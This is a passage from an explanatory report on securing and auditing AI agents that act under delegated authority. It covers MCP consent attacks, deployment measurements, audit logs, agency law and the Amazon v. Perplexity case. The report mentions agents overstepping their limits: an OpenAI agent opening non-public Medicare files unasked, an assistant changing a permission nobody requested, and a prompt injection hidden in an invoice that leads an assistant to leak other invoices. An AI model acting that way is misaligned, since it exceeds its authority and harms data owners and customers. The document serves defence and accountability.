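An MCP server can also become a confused deputy when it connects many clients to an outside service under a single client ID. Alice approves the connection once, and the outside service records her consent in a cookie in her browser. An attacker then registers his own client with the MCP server and gets Alice to click a link. Because of the cookie, the outside service skips its consent screen, and the attacker receives a code he can exchange for access as Alice.

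To prevent this, MCP requires such a server to get Alice's consent for each client before sending her to the outside service. The consent page must show the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the result, and the server must reject any address that doesn't exactly match the registered one. This defence depends on Alice noticing an unfamiliar client, and an attacker who registers a client can usually choose its name. The July revision discourages automatic registration in favour of a client ID that is a web address where the client publishes its details. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company, though an attacker can still buy a similar-looking domain.

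### Measurements of deployed MCP servers

At Fudan University and Central South University, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, identified 7,973 live servers on the internet:

| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
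| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

About 70% of these servers therefore don't use OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) puts the figure at 91.8% of 414 servers, and reports that some static tokens were predictable or empty. The figures may differ because of how each team chose its servers.

Many of the open servers probably hold nothing valuable. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection, and most appeared to be tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including addresses and phone numbers. The company had meant to keep that server internal and forgot to add authentication.

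The team tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Of these servers, 96.6% had flaws involving the automatic registration of new clients, which the attack on Alice's consent exploits. But the team tested only servers that offered such registration and excluded 316 that it couldn't reach because of strict company controls, so the result may not apply to well-protected internal servers. Eighty-one of the tested servers also connected to another service on the user's behalf, a setup in which passthrough is tempting.

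Hosting platforms can enforce authentication on every server they host. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server on Smithery's hosting platform allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Smithery requires a token at a gateway in front of all the servers it hosts, so authentication doesn't depend on each developer setting it up correctly. A company could do the same for its own MCP servers, though the gateway would need as much protection as a credential broker.

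### Checks for stolen and forged delegation

A reviewer should run these on test accounts, with the permission of whoever operates each system:

| Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Link a new chat account to a colleague's account using only her email address | The link works without any action on her own device |
| Compare the secrets that integrations use in the test and production systems | Both systems use the same secret |
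| Start an agent that the company has not deployed to any channel | The agent runs |
| Copy a live token to another computer and use it there | The service accepts it |
| Repeat a key-bound request without its proof, then with an old proof | Either request works |
| Revoke everything one integration holds, then try its refresh token | The integration gets a new access token |
| Search the data that the integration could read for passwords and keys | Any turn up that are still valid |
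| List everyone who can add a credential to a blueprint, including its owners | The list contains ordinary developers' accounts |
| Add a test credential to a blueprint, then remove it | Nobody receives an alert |
| List the agents that come from other organisations' blueprints | One of them can reset logins or assign roles |
| Send an MCP server a valid token meant for a different service | The server accepts it |
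| Compare the token an MCP server receives with the one it sends on | They are identical, or the second doesn't identify the user |
| Approve one MCP client, then connect a second | No new consent page appears |

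## Recording and reconstructing who did what for whom

On Thursday morning, the customer who owed invoice 3088 complains to Alice that he paid it the evening before and got a reminder anyway. Her company has to find out which program sent the email, whether she asked for it, and why it went out. It can only do that if its systems kept the right records on Wednesday night.

### The evidence each component can supply

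No single component has all the information an investigator needs: which agent acted, in which run, for whom, under which grant, in response to what request, with whose approval, and with what result.

| What the investigator needs | Who can supply it | What the token contains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the particular run | The authorization server identifies the agent; the agent's platform numbers its runs | The agent, but usually not the run |
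| The person | The authorization server | The person's ID |
| The grant | The authorization server | A scope or a list of details, and an expiry time |
| The request | The chat application where Alice typed it | Nothing |
| The approval | The page where she approved | At most a digest of what she approved |
| The result | The service that carried out the action | Nothing |

The authorization server issues a token before the agent uses it, so the token can't contain the result of the agent's action. If an agent signs in with a customer's password and one-time code, nothing in the session records the agent, as Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) notes.

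Each grant needs a separate record, because a scope leaves out most of the grant's terms. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank says that each grant should identify the principal, whoever gave the authority, and the party that uses it. It should also state what that party may do and within what limits, whether it can act alone or only jointly, how long the grant lasts, whether it is still in force, and whether that party can pass the authority on. The principal and the person who gives the authority can be different people, as when a parent authorizes an agent to act for a child, and a record with room for only one name would leave one of them out.

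### An email traced through three Microsoft logs

Graeber works through an investigation like this in the last of three articles for Red Canary. In the incident he staged, an Entra agent sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address on behalf of an employee. Graeber played the employee, the organisation was the fictional ContosoCorp, and the agent's blueprint had "NOT FOR PROD" in its name, but Microsoft's systems produced the log entries, on 8 May 2026.

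He started with the entry from Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, and found the matching entries in two other logs:

| Log | What its entry shows alone | Field with the token's ID | Field with the request's ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The agent's ID, the employee's address, the recipient, the subject and the time | "UniqueTokenId" | "ClientRequestId" |
| Microsoft Graph activity | An accepted request to send mail from the employee's account, the token's permissions and the caller's network address | "SignInActivityId" | "ClientRequestId" |
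| Sign-in | The agent's name and blueprint, and the person it acted for | "UniqueTokenIdentifier" | None that matches |

The same token ID appears in all three logs, under a different field name in each. An agent can use one token for many requests, so the token ID alone might match a hundred emails. The request ID, which Exchange and Graph both recorded, identifies this email.

The Exchange entry listed the sender's network address as 40.126.23.26, which belongs to Microsoft. The Graph entry contained the address the call came from, 51.3.97.221. Without it, an investigator might have spent a long time looking at Microsoft's servers. The sign-in entry gave the agent's name, Agent001, while the other two had only an ID. Graeber could state from the three entries together that Agent001 sent this email on the employee's behalf, through Graph, from 51.3.97.221.

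Matching the entries by time would have been risky. Exchange and Graph both recorded the token's issue time as 15:21:45, but the sign-in log recorded the sign-in at 15:26:45, five minutes later, and the email went out at 15:27:05. The Exchange entry shows that the agent asked for no copy to be saved in the Sent folder, so the employee wouldn't have found the email there.

Entra's audit log contained the consent that made this possible. At 15:06, the employee's account had given a client application access to the agent's blueprint. The consent type was "AllPrincipals", which covers every user in the organisation, although Graeber describes it as one user's consent. The initiator's display name was "Azure ESTS Service", and the employee's address was in a separate field, so a search for his name could easily have missed the entry.

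None of these entries contains a prompt or the text of the email. The calling software identified itself as PowerShell, a scripting tool. The logs would probably look the same whether a language model decided to send the email or a person ran a script with the agent's credentials.

### How Entra files agents' activity

Entra has no separate audit log for agents. Microsoft records each event under the older type of identity on which it built that part of the agent:

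| What happened | How the audit log records it | "agentType" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone created a blueprint | "Add application" | "agenticApp" |
| Someone created an agent | "Add service principal" (a program's identity within one organisation) | "agenticAppInstance" |
| Someone created a user account for an agent | "Add user" | "agentIDuser" |

Without the "agentType" field, the last event looks like a new employee joining. An investigator who searched only service principals would also miss anything the agent did through its user account.

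The field can go missing when a company exports its logs. A script that downloads them through Graph has to send an extra header to receive the value "agentIDuser" or the value for a blueprint principal. A company whose script omits the header could find months later that its archive doesn't distinguish agents' accounts from people's.

Sign-ins are more scattered, because an agent's sign-in can appear in any of four logs. Graeber ran each of Entra's three agent flows and compared the results:

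| How the agent signed in | Sign-in log | "agentSubjectType" |
|---|---|---|
| As itself | Service principals | Not needed to identify the flow |
| With its own user account | Non-interactive users | "agentIDuser" |
| On behalf of a person | Non-interactive users | "notAgentic" |

In the last row, "notAgentic" describes the person, not the sign-in. An analyst who filtered out every entry with that value would discard all the delegated sign-ins. Microsoft provides no field that identifies the flow, so this rule is an inference from one researcher's tests. A company that relies on it should repeat the tests from time to time.

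### Authority used, action requested, action approved

The staged logs establish that Agent001 used the employee's authority. They don't establish that he asked for the email or that he approved it. A log column labelled "initiated by" or "authorized by" can blur these claims, although any of them can be true without the others:

| Case | Alice's authority used | She asked for it | She approved it |
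|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's note gets the assistant to read other invoices | Yes | No | No |
| The assistant looks up the 12 invoices so that it can write her reminders | Yes | Yes, by implication | No |
| A misleading screen gets her to approve a thirteenth reminder | Yes | No | Yes |
| She asks for 12 reminders and approves the recipients and template | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for any text she didn't see |

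A log that copies only the token's identity fields would contain the same two names in all four cases. Six national cybersecurity agencies, quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, warn that misusing an agent under a trusted identity produces audit logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection". A stronger login doesn't help much. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov worries that agents can show a valid passkey login when nobody has verified the specific intent.

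The company should record each claim in its own field, along with the evidence for it, and leave the field empty if there is no evidence. For the request, the evidence is Alice's message as the chat application received it. The assistant's summary of that message is a poor substitute, because a hijacked assistant could write a false one. Even Alice's original words may be too vague to show exactly what she wanted done.

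### A complete record for invoice 3088

Here is a record of the disputed reminder, with invented field names and values:

```
{
  "event":    "reminder-3088",
  "trace":    "task-7719",
  "time":     "2026-10-07T23:00:04Z",
  "agent":    { "id": "billing-assistant", "run": "run-52",
                "issuer": "company-login-service" },
  "person":   { "id": "alice", "issuer": "company-login-service" },
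  "token":    "token-a91",
  "grant":    { "id": "grant-308", "type": "payment_reminder",
                "expires": "2026-10-08T06:00:00Z" },
  "asked":    { "by": "alice", "message": "chat-1140",
                "time": "2026-10-07T17:56:20Z" },
  "approved": { "by": "alice", "method": "passkey",
                "covers": "12 recipients, template, limits",
                "screen": "<hash of the page she saw>",
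                "time": "2026-10-07T17:59:10Z" },
  "basis":    { "invoice_status": "unpaid",
                "read": "2026-10-07T17:57:02Z" },
  "action":   { "service": "reminder-service", "operation": "send",
                "invoice": "3088", "template": "overdue_notice_v3",
                "content": "<hash of the email>" },
  "decision": { "outcome": "allowed", "policy": "reminders-v7",
                "count": "6 of 12" },
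  "result":   { "mail_system": "accepted", "message": "mail-8842" }
}
```

At 17:56 on Wednesday, Alice asked for the reminders in the chat application. At 17:57, the assistant checked invoice 3088, which was unpaid at the time. At 17:59, Alice used her passkey to approve the recipients, the template and the limits. At 23:00, in run 52, the assistant asked the reminder service to email the customer. The service allowed this as the sixth of 12 reminders under version 7 of the policy, and the mail system accepted the message.

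Suppose the company's payment records show that the customer's money arrived at 20:14. The assistant had Alice's authority, and she had requested and approved the email, but it was wrong because nothing rechecked the invoice in the five hours before it went out. The reminder service should check the invoice's status just before sending. Without the "basis" field, the company might have concluded that the assistant misread the invoice.

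The reminder service writes "action", "decision" and "result", and copies the agent and the person from the token. The chat application, the approval page, the invoice database and the authorization server each record their own part, and the "trace" value links these records. The assistant supplies only the run number, so it can't misreport its own behaviour. The records still have gaps, because "accepted" doesn't mean that the customer received the email, and the two hashes are useful only if somebody kept the page and the email.

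The company needs similar records for calls that a service refused. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a product that protects records of refusals as well as approvals, since both are evidence of whether a control worked. The product keeps the full record, not a sample, and stores it separately from incident monitoring. It also records the policy behind each decision, because the settings may have changed by the time someone investigates. An investigator still has to check the application's own records for the business outcome, as with the payment at 20:14.

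A good test is to pick a sent email at random and ask somebody who didn't build the system to explain it using only the records.

### Signed and tamper-evident records

The reminder service could sign the record for invoice 3088. A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't stop the person with the key from deleting the record or signing a different version.

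Linking the records makes changes easier to detect. Each record gets a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short, practically unique fingerprint. If someone alters the sixth record, its fingerprint and all later ones change. But an operator who controls the whole log can recompute them all. Someone outside the operator's control can detect this only by comparing the log with a fingerprint saved before the change.

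Traefik's product sends fingerprints of its log entries to a transparency log, which accepts additions but no changes, while the entries stay in the customer's storage. According to Help Net Security, separately administered witnesses make it possible to detect a rewritten or shortened history even if the operator has the signing key. This protection covers only entries included in a checkpoint that a witness has already received. If the witness received a checkpoint every hour, on the half-hour, the operator could rewrite the record of the 23:00 reminder until 23:30.

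Attestation ties a record to the software and configuration that were running at the time (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*). TRACE, a specification the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026, does this with hardware. Its records link an agent's software, policies, data classifications and tools to the environment in which it ran, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. Aaron Fulkerson, chief executive of OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, says it can prove what agents "actually did".

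That claim seems too strong. The hardware could confirm that the approved assistant ran under the approved policy even if a customer's note had hijacked the assistant. Signatures, transparency logs and attestation also cannot show that Alice wanted the email.

They also don't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. Comparing counts from separately run systems can reveal simpler omissions. If the mail system sent 13 emails and the reminder service recorded 12, one record is missing.

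Many companies won't need this machinery for most of their agents. *EP Architecture* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, warns that an operator's log is not by itself evidence against a dishonest operator, but it accepts ordinary logging within one trusted organisation that doesn't need to show outsiders independent evidence. Alice's employer could probably settle the complaint about invoice 3088 with ordinary logs, as long as the assistant can't edit them. Signed and witnessed records are more justified for the lookups at the freight company, because either company might dispute the other's account.

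### The AUDIT proposal

Records from two companies are hard to combine if each uses its own format. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a traveller who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. She wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents went wrong.

Their draft proposes four types of record:

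| Record | What it covers | Example from Alice's task |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Her request and her passkey approval |
| Action | A call, at the point where it took effect | The email about invoice 3088 |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, with its limits | The assistant lets the drafting agent read 12 invoices |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | Her grant starts, narrows or expires |

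The records for a task share a trace ID, and each points to the event that led to it. An auditor can arrange the authorization transitions in sequence to work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment, then compare that with what it did.

Three of the draft's sample records share a trace ID. At 10:00, an agent creates a calendar event. At 10:01, it gives a sub-agent permission to send email. At 10:02, the user approves an expansion of access from reading the calendar to writing to it. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer these only to illustrate the format and probably didn't mean them as a single run. An auditor who read them as one would find that the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before it had permission, and gave the sub-agent a permission to send email that no record shows the agent had.

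Other details of the draft are unsettled. In the overview, agents generate the action records, but in later passages the records are produced where the call takes effect. The second approach is safer because the architecture treats the agent as untrusted. The text defines the user as the subject of every token, but the sample token has the agent as its subject. The draft also depends on 15 other specifications, ten of them unfinished.

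Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz first proposed AUDIT, an IETF working group on this, in May 2026. The group would define record formats and ways to pass the linking IDs between services, but not auditing policies or compliance rules. In reply, an engineer named Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie, an API key or a custom session token. This matters because a service that receives only a shared key has no token from which to copy Alice's name.

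In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind requested a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting where IETF participants discuss whether to start a new group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, and the request's public history does not include a reason. But Flanagan confirms that a session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and included half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. It is unclear whether the session will lead to a working group, and the architecture draft is still an individual submission.

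### The privacy cost of attribution

Companies that handle Alice's task can follow it across other companies using the same trace ID an investigator would use. Flanagan argues that agents' requests can be more revealing than web browsing because they may include a person's reasons and constraints. Someone might ask for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of that, but companies could use a shared trace ID to combine what each of them knows.

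Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes two ways this could happen. If a couple's household agent shows the same key everywhere, sites can track where the couple travels. If sites instead check agents against a central list, whoever runs the list sees every booking. The company Indicio sells an alternative that binds each agent to a credential from a government or a bank. That could create the same problem if the agent had to show every site the same identifier from the credential.

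Kühlewind and Birkholz largely accept the objection. They note that the information passed to another company can reveal the rough size and shape of a task and every party that took part earlier. Their replies all keep some information from some of the parties:

| Measure | What it hides | What it leaves exposed or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different ID at each service | The connection between a person's activities | Someone has to keep a list that matches the IDs |
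| Replace the chain with an opaque reference at the company's boundary | The earlier people and agents | Only the originating company can look up the reference |
| Encrypt the linking ID so that only a chosen auditor can read it | The connection, from the services themselves | The auditor can still see it |
| Register a hash instead of the content | Prompts and results | That an interaction took place, and when |

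Hashing does little to protect short or predictable content. If a record contained only the hash of an invoice number, someone could hash all 10,000 possible numbers and find the match almost instantly. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret.

The company also has to limit what it keeps about its own staff. Alice's messages to the assistant may mention her health or her colleagues, which have nothing to do with invoice 3088. The company could delete the messages after a few months and keep the IDs and hashes for longer. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of a message is genuine, but nobody can recover a deleted message from the hash.

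The freight company can look up three shipments without knowing Alice's name, as long as it has proof that her employer authorized the lookup and a reference that the employer can trace back to her if there is a dispute. But the freight company then depends on the employer to keep the matching record and to be honest about it. The employer could deposit an encrypted copy with an independent auditor, but then the auditor would hold records of who asked for what.

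## When the named person answers for what the agent did

The record for invoice 3088 shows that Alice requested and approved the reminder, but she isn't necessarily to blame for it. The customer paid after she approved the email, and other people at her company built the service that sent it without checking again for payment.

Flanagan thinks liability may be the best reason to identify agents. If her agent goes over budget on a trip, or buys something she told it not to, records of who was involved, what authority they had and what they did should help someone decide who bears the cost. Those records are evidence, but the decision depends on the law, contracts and, inside a company, the employer's rules.

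In *Who is the 'I' in AI*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose settling liability in advance by cryptographically binding an agent's actions to a human owner, who then can't disown them. They call this "delegated liability". They would also tie collateral to those actions, which could give an injured party something to claim. This makes some sense in their example of a financial market, where the owner of a trading bot presumably keeps its profits. In an office, a signature could prove that Alice delegated a task to the assistant, but not that she caused the harm or could have prevented it.

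### Authority in the law of agency

The law of agency determines when one person's acts bind another. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US common law that courts often consult, an agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. If Alice asked a junior colleague to send the 12 reminders, he would have actual authority to send them but not to offer anyone a discount.

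Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's conduct. If the company gave the colleague the title of credit manager, a customer might reasonably assume he could offer discounts, and a discount that nobody had permitted could bind the company. A company can also ratify an act, which means approving it afterwards. If it learned all the material facts about the discount and then accepted the lower payment, the discount would bind it as if it had authorized the offer from the start.

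The principal in this legal sense is Alice's employer, not Alice. The customers owe the company money, and she is collecting it as part of her job. Alice is the "human principal" in the token because the agent uses her rights. A company generally answers to outsiders for what its employees do in the course of their work, so a customer harmed by a reminder would usually make a claim against the company, whichever name was in the log.

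The assistant isn't an agent in the legal sense either. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, its user faces the same consequences as with any other instrument, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction. This can be harsher than the rule for human agents. A company can sometimes escape a bargain by showing that an employee had no authority to make it, but it can't so easily argue that a tool exceeded its authority. It would have to rely on other defences, such as mistake.

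### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. If a shopping agent buys a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, its user can't cancel the contract merely because she was asleep at the time.

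Section 14 doesn't establish whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and allows any kind of proof, including evidence that a security procedure works. A token that identifies Alice would be useful evidence, but she could rebut it by showing that somebody had stolen the token.

Section 10 offers limited relief to an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. That could help a shopper who types 100 when she means 10, but it fits poorly if her own agent makes the mistake. The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, though an official comment leaves room for courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to software that learns.

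A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a company's own software. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the lower fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information.

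British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part less than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It didn't need to identify an employee who had written or approved the answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot wasn't using anyone's delegated rights. Still, similar reasoning could apply to a false statement in one of Alice's reminders.

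### Amazon v. Perplexity

Someone who uses an agent for her own shopping has no employer to answer for her. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity raises the further question of whether a shopper's permission allows an agent to enter a website when the site's owner objects.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse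 Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

Amazon had a precedent in its favour. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have willingly shared their logins with it, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. In March 2026, the district judge barred Comet's assistant from Amazon on similar grounds. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she found it likely that Perplexity lacked the permission it needed from Amazon, whatever Amazon's customers had allowed. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that she considered it a close question. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping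 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court put her order on hold while it heard the case.

On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers had never entered Amazon's. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports that Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser feature that fills in a user's address. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the store, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's own. Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung as suggesting another view, that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters.

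On 4 August, the appeals court lifted the ban. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains unauthorized access, which the court read as meaning a person. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon, since the user's browser had sent the requests. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of such browsers to criminal charges.

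The ruling helps Perplexity by treating the user as the person who acted, but this could leave the user more exposed to other claims. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Contract claims can be costly. Ropes & Gray cite LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's site. LinkedIn lost an important CFAA ruling, but a court later found that hiQ had broken the user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Amazon has a commercial reason not to sue its own customers, though it could close their accounts.

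The August decision is also narrow. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims, and Ropes & Gray warn that a product whose servers contact a website directly might get a different result. On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

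Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge cut back the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Distinguishing between devices would make sense if the assistant reaches Amazon differently on them, since the August decision depended heavily on which computer made contact. The ruling doesn't establish that Perplexity broke the law.

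### The user's permission and the owner's

In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued that the August ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents. Perplexity defends people's right to choose their own AI. It also accuses Amazon of wanting to keep agents out because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

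The dispute has spread to Meta's assistant, Muse, which Amazon began blocking on 20 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

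Amazon's request for openness is reasonable, and delegation with a visible agent would satisfy it. But a shop that can identify agents can also turn away those that skip its advertisements, which gives developers a reason to hide them. A delegated OAuth token requires permission from both the user and the site, while an agent that operates the user's browser may have only the user's permission.

### Actions that no user asked for

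In the August ruling, the court assumed that a user had given the agent a task. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, though no user had asked it to. If no user is involved and software is treated as a tool, the person who gained access would be whoever was running the agent. But the CFAA also requires intent, and a developer may not have known what its agent was doing. John Hinderaker, another judge in the Perplexity case, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia.

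Whatever a court decides about the CFAA, the organisation that started the agent, gave it tools and could stop it should answer for the run. Its records should name it as the responsible party and leave blank the field for the person who requested the run. If an engineer's login happened to start the process, entering her name there would falsely record that the agent was acting for her. The owner of the files mainly needs to reach the organisation to find out what the agent copied, make sure the access has ended and warn anyone affected.

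Many cases fall in between. In Vuppala's test, described earlier, a person mentioned an absent dashboard owner and a deadline but never told the assistant to change the permission. She would be responsible for what she asked, but the unauthorized step came from how the assistant worked and the access it had.

### Sponsors and owners

Companies need to make someone responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. In Microsoft Entra, an agent can have owners, who manage it technically, and sponsors, who are accountable for its purpose and continued use. The sponsor of a billing assistant might be the finance manager who wanted it.

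According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, sponsors can disable an agent, delete it in a way that others can reverse, and change who its sponsors are. Only an owner or administrator can turn a disabled agent back on. This division seems sensible, because a sponsor can stop an agent quickly but can't undo somebody else's decision to stop it.

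A sponsor may still have trouble judging what the agent did. Microsoft's portal shows agents' access and activity, but in Graeber's investigation the logs contained neither the prompt nor the text of the email. The finance manager could disable the assistant after a complaint without being able to tell whether Alice had asked for the email.

Administrators can also choose the wrong control. A Conditional Access policy aimed at an agent doesn't apply when the agent acts on behalf of a user, because Entra evaluates the user instead. If an administrator tried to block the billing assistant this way, it could keep sending Alice's reminders. Disabling the agent's identity should be more effective. Disabling a whole blueprint in every tenant can also break related agents at other organisations.

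An agent that works under its own identity may keep running after its sponsor leaves the company. Microsoft is previewing policies that can require a minimum number of sponsors, periodically prompt them to confirm that an agent is still needed, and act if nobody responds. A separate preview policy warns an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

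The inactivity policy wouldn't catch the job that lists overdue invoices each month, because that job never goes 60 days without running. It could continue for years after everyone who understood it had left. Periodic confirmation would be more useful here, with at least two sponsors and a fallback address for warnings.

Blackburn and colleagues let an agent's registration record name a responsible role, such as the head of accounts receivable, instead of a person. The record then still identifies someone responsible after a resignation, as long as somebody fills the post. They also warn that an agent can produce a valid signature after its sponsor's authority has changed, so they would check that authority at the time of each transaction. A small company could start inexpensively by comparing its list of sponsors with its list of current employees each week.

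NIST's current work doesn't yet settle who should have these duties. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues doesn't make any particular person liable for an agent's actions. NIST's older *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary and covers AI in general, does call for organisations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks, and for executives to take responsibility for decisions about those risks. Naming a clerk in a token wouldn't meet either expectation.

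### Dividing responsibility by control

A system that records Alice's name on every action could make her an easy scapegoat. She didn't choose the assistant, write its software or set its permissions, and she may be much more junior than the people who did. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over.

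The best reply is to divide responsibility by what each party decided, could see and could have stopped. This doesn't excuse Alice from everything, since she might approve a recipient she knows is wrong. But it requires the company to examine its own choices before it disciplines her. Here is how it might apply to three versions of her case:

| What goes wrong | Alice | Her company | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
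| The reminder for invoice 3022 goes to the wrong customer | Responsible if she entered the wrong address, or approved a screen that clearly showed it | Responsible if its records were wrong, or it let the model choose the address | The vendor, if its software replaced a correct address |
| A hidden instruction on invoice 3057 makes the assistant email other customers' invoices to an outsider | Little or no responsibility, as she never saw the note | Responsible for letting customers' text reach a model that could read other invoices and send mail | The customer who wrote the instruction; the vendor, if it hid a known weakness |
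| The assistant has an unnecessary permission to change amounts, and halves invoice 3125 | Little responsibility, unless she requested that access or ignored a clear warning | Responsible for granting the permission and failing to review it | The vendor, if its product required the permission without good reason |

An email sent to the wrong recipient is the hardest case to judge, because so much depends on the approval screen. If it showed 12 names and one was plainly wrong, Alice should probably have noticed, but if she had to approve 200 emails in ten minutes, whoever designed that process bears much of the blame. A record that she clicked "Approve" would look the same in both situations.

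The logs may be most misleading about the assistant's excess permission. Alice is allowed to correct invoices herself, so a change made with her delegated token would be under her name and within her rights. To find out why the assistant could make the change, an investigator would need to know who set the limit on its permissions. The company should therefore record who approved each permission and policy version, as well as who asked for each task.

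This division is mainly for use inside the company and with its vendors. A customer whose invoices have leaked shouldn't have to wait while the company and a vendor argue about percentages. The company would normally have to deal with the customer's claim first, then try to recover part of the cost from the vendor if their contract allows it.
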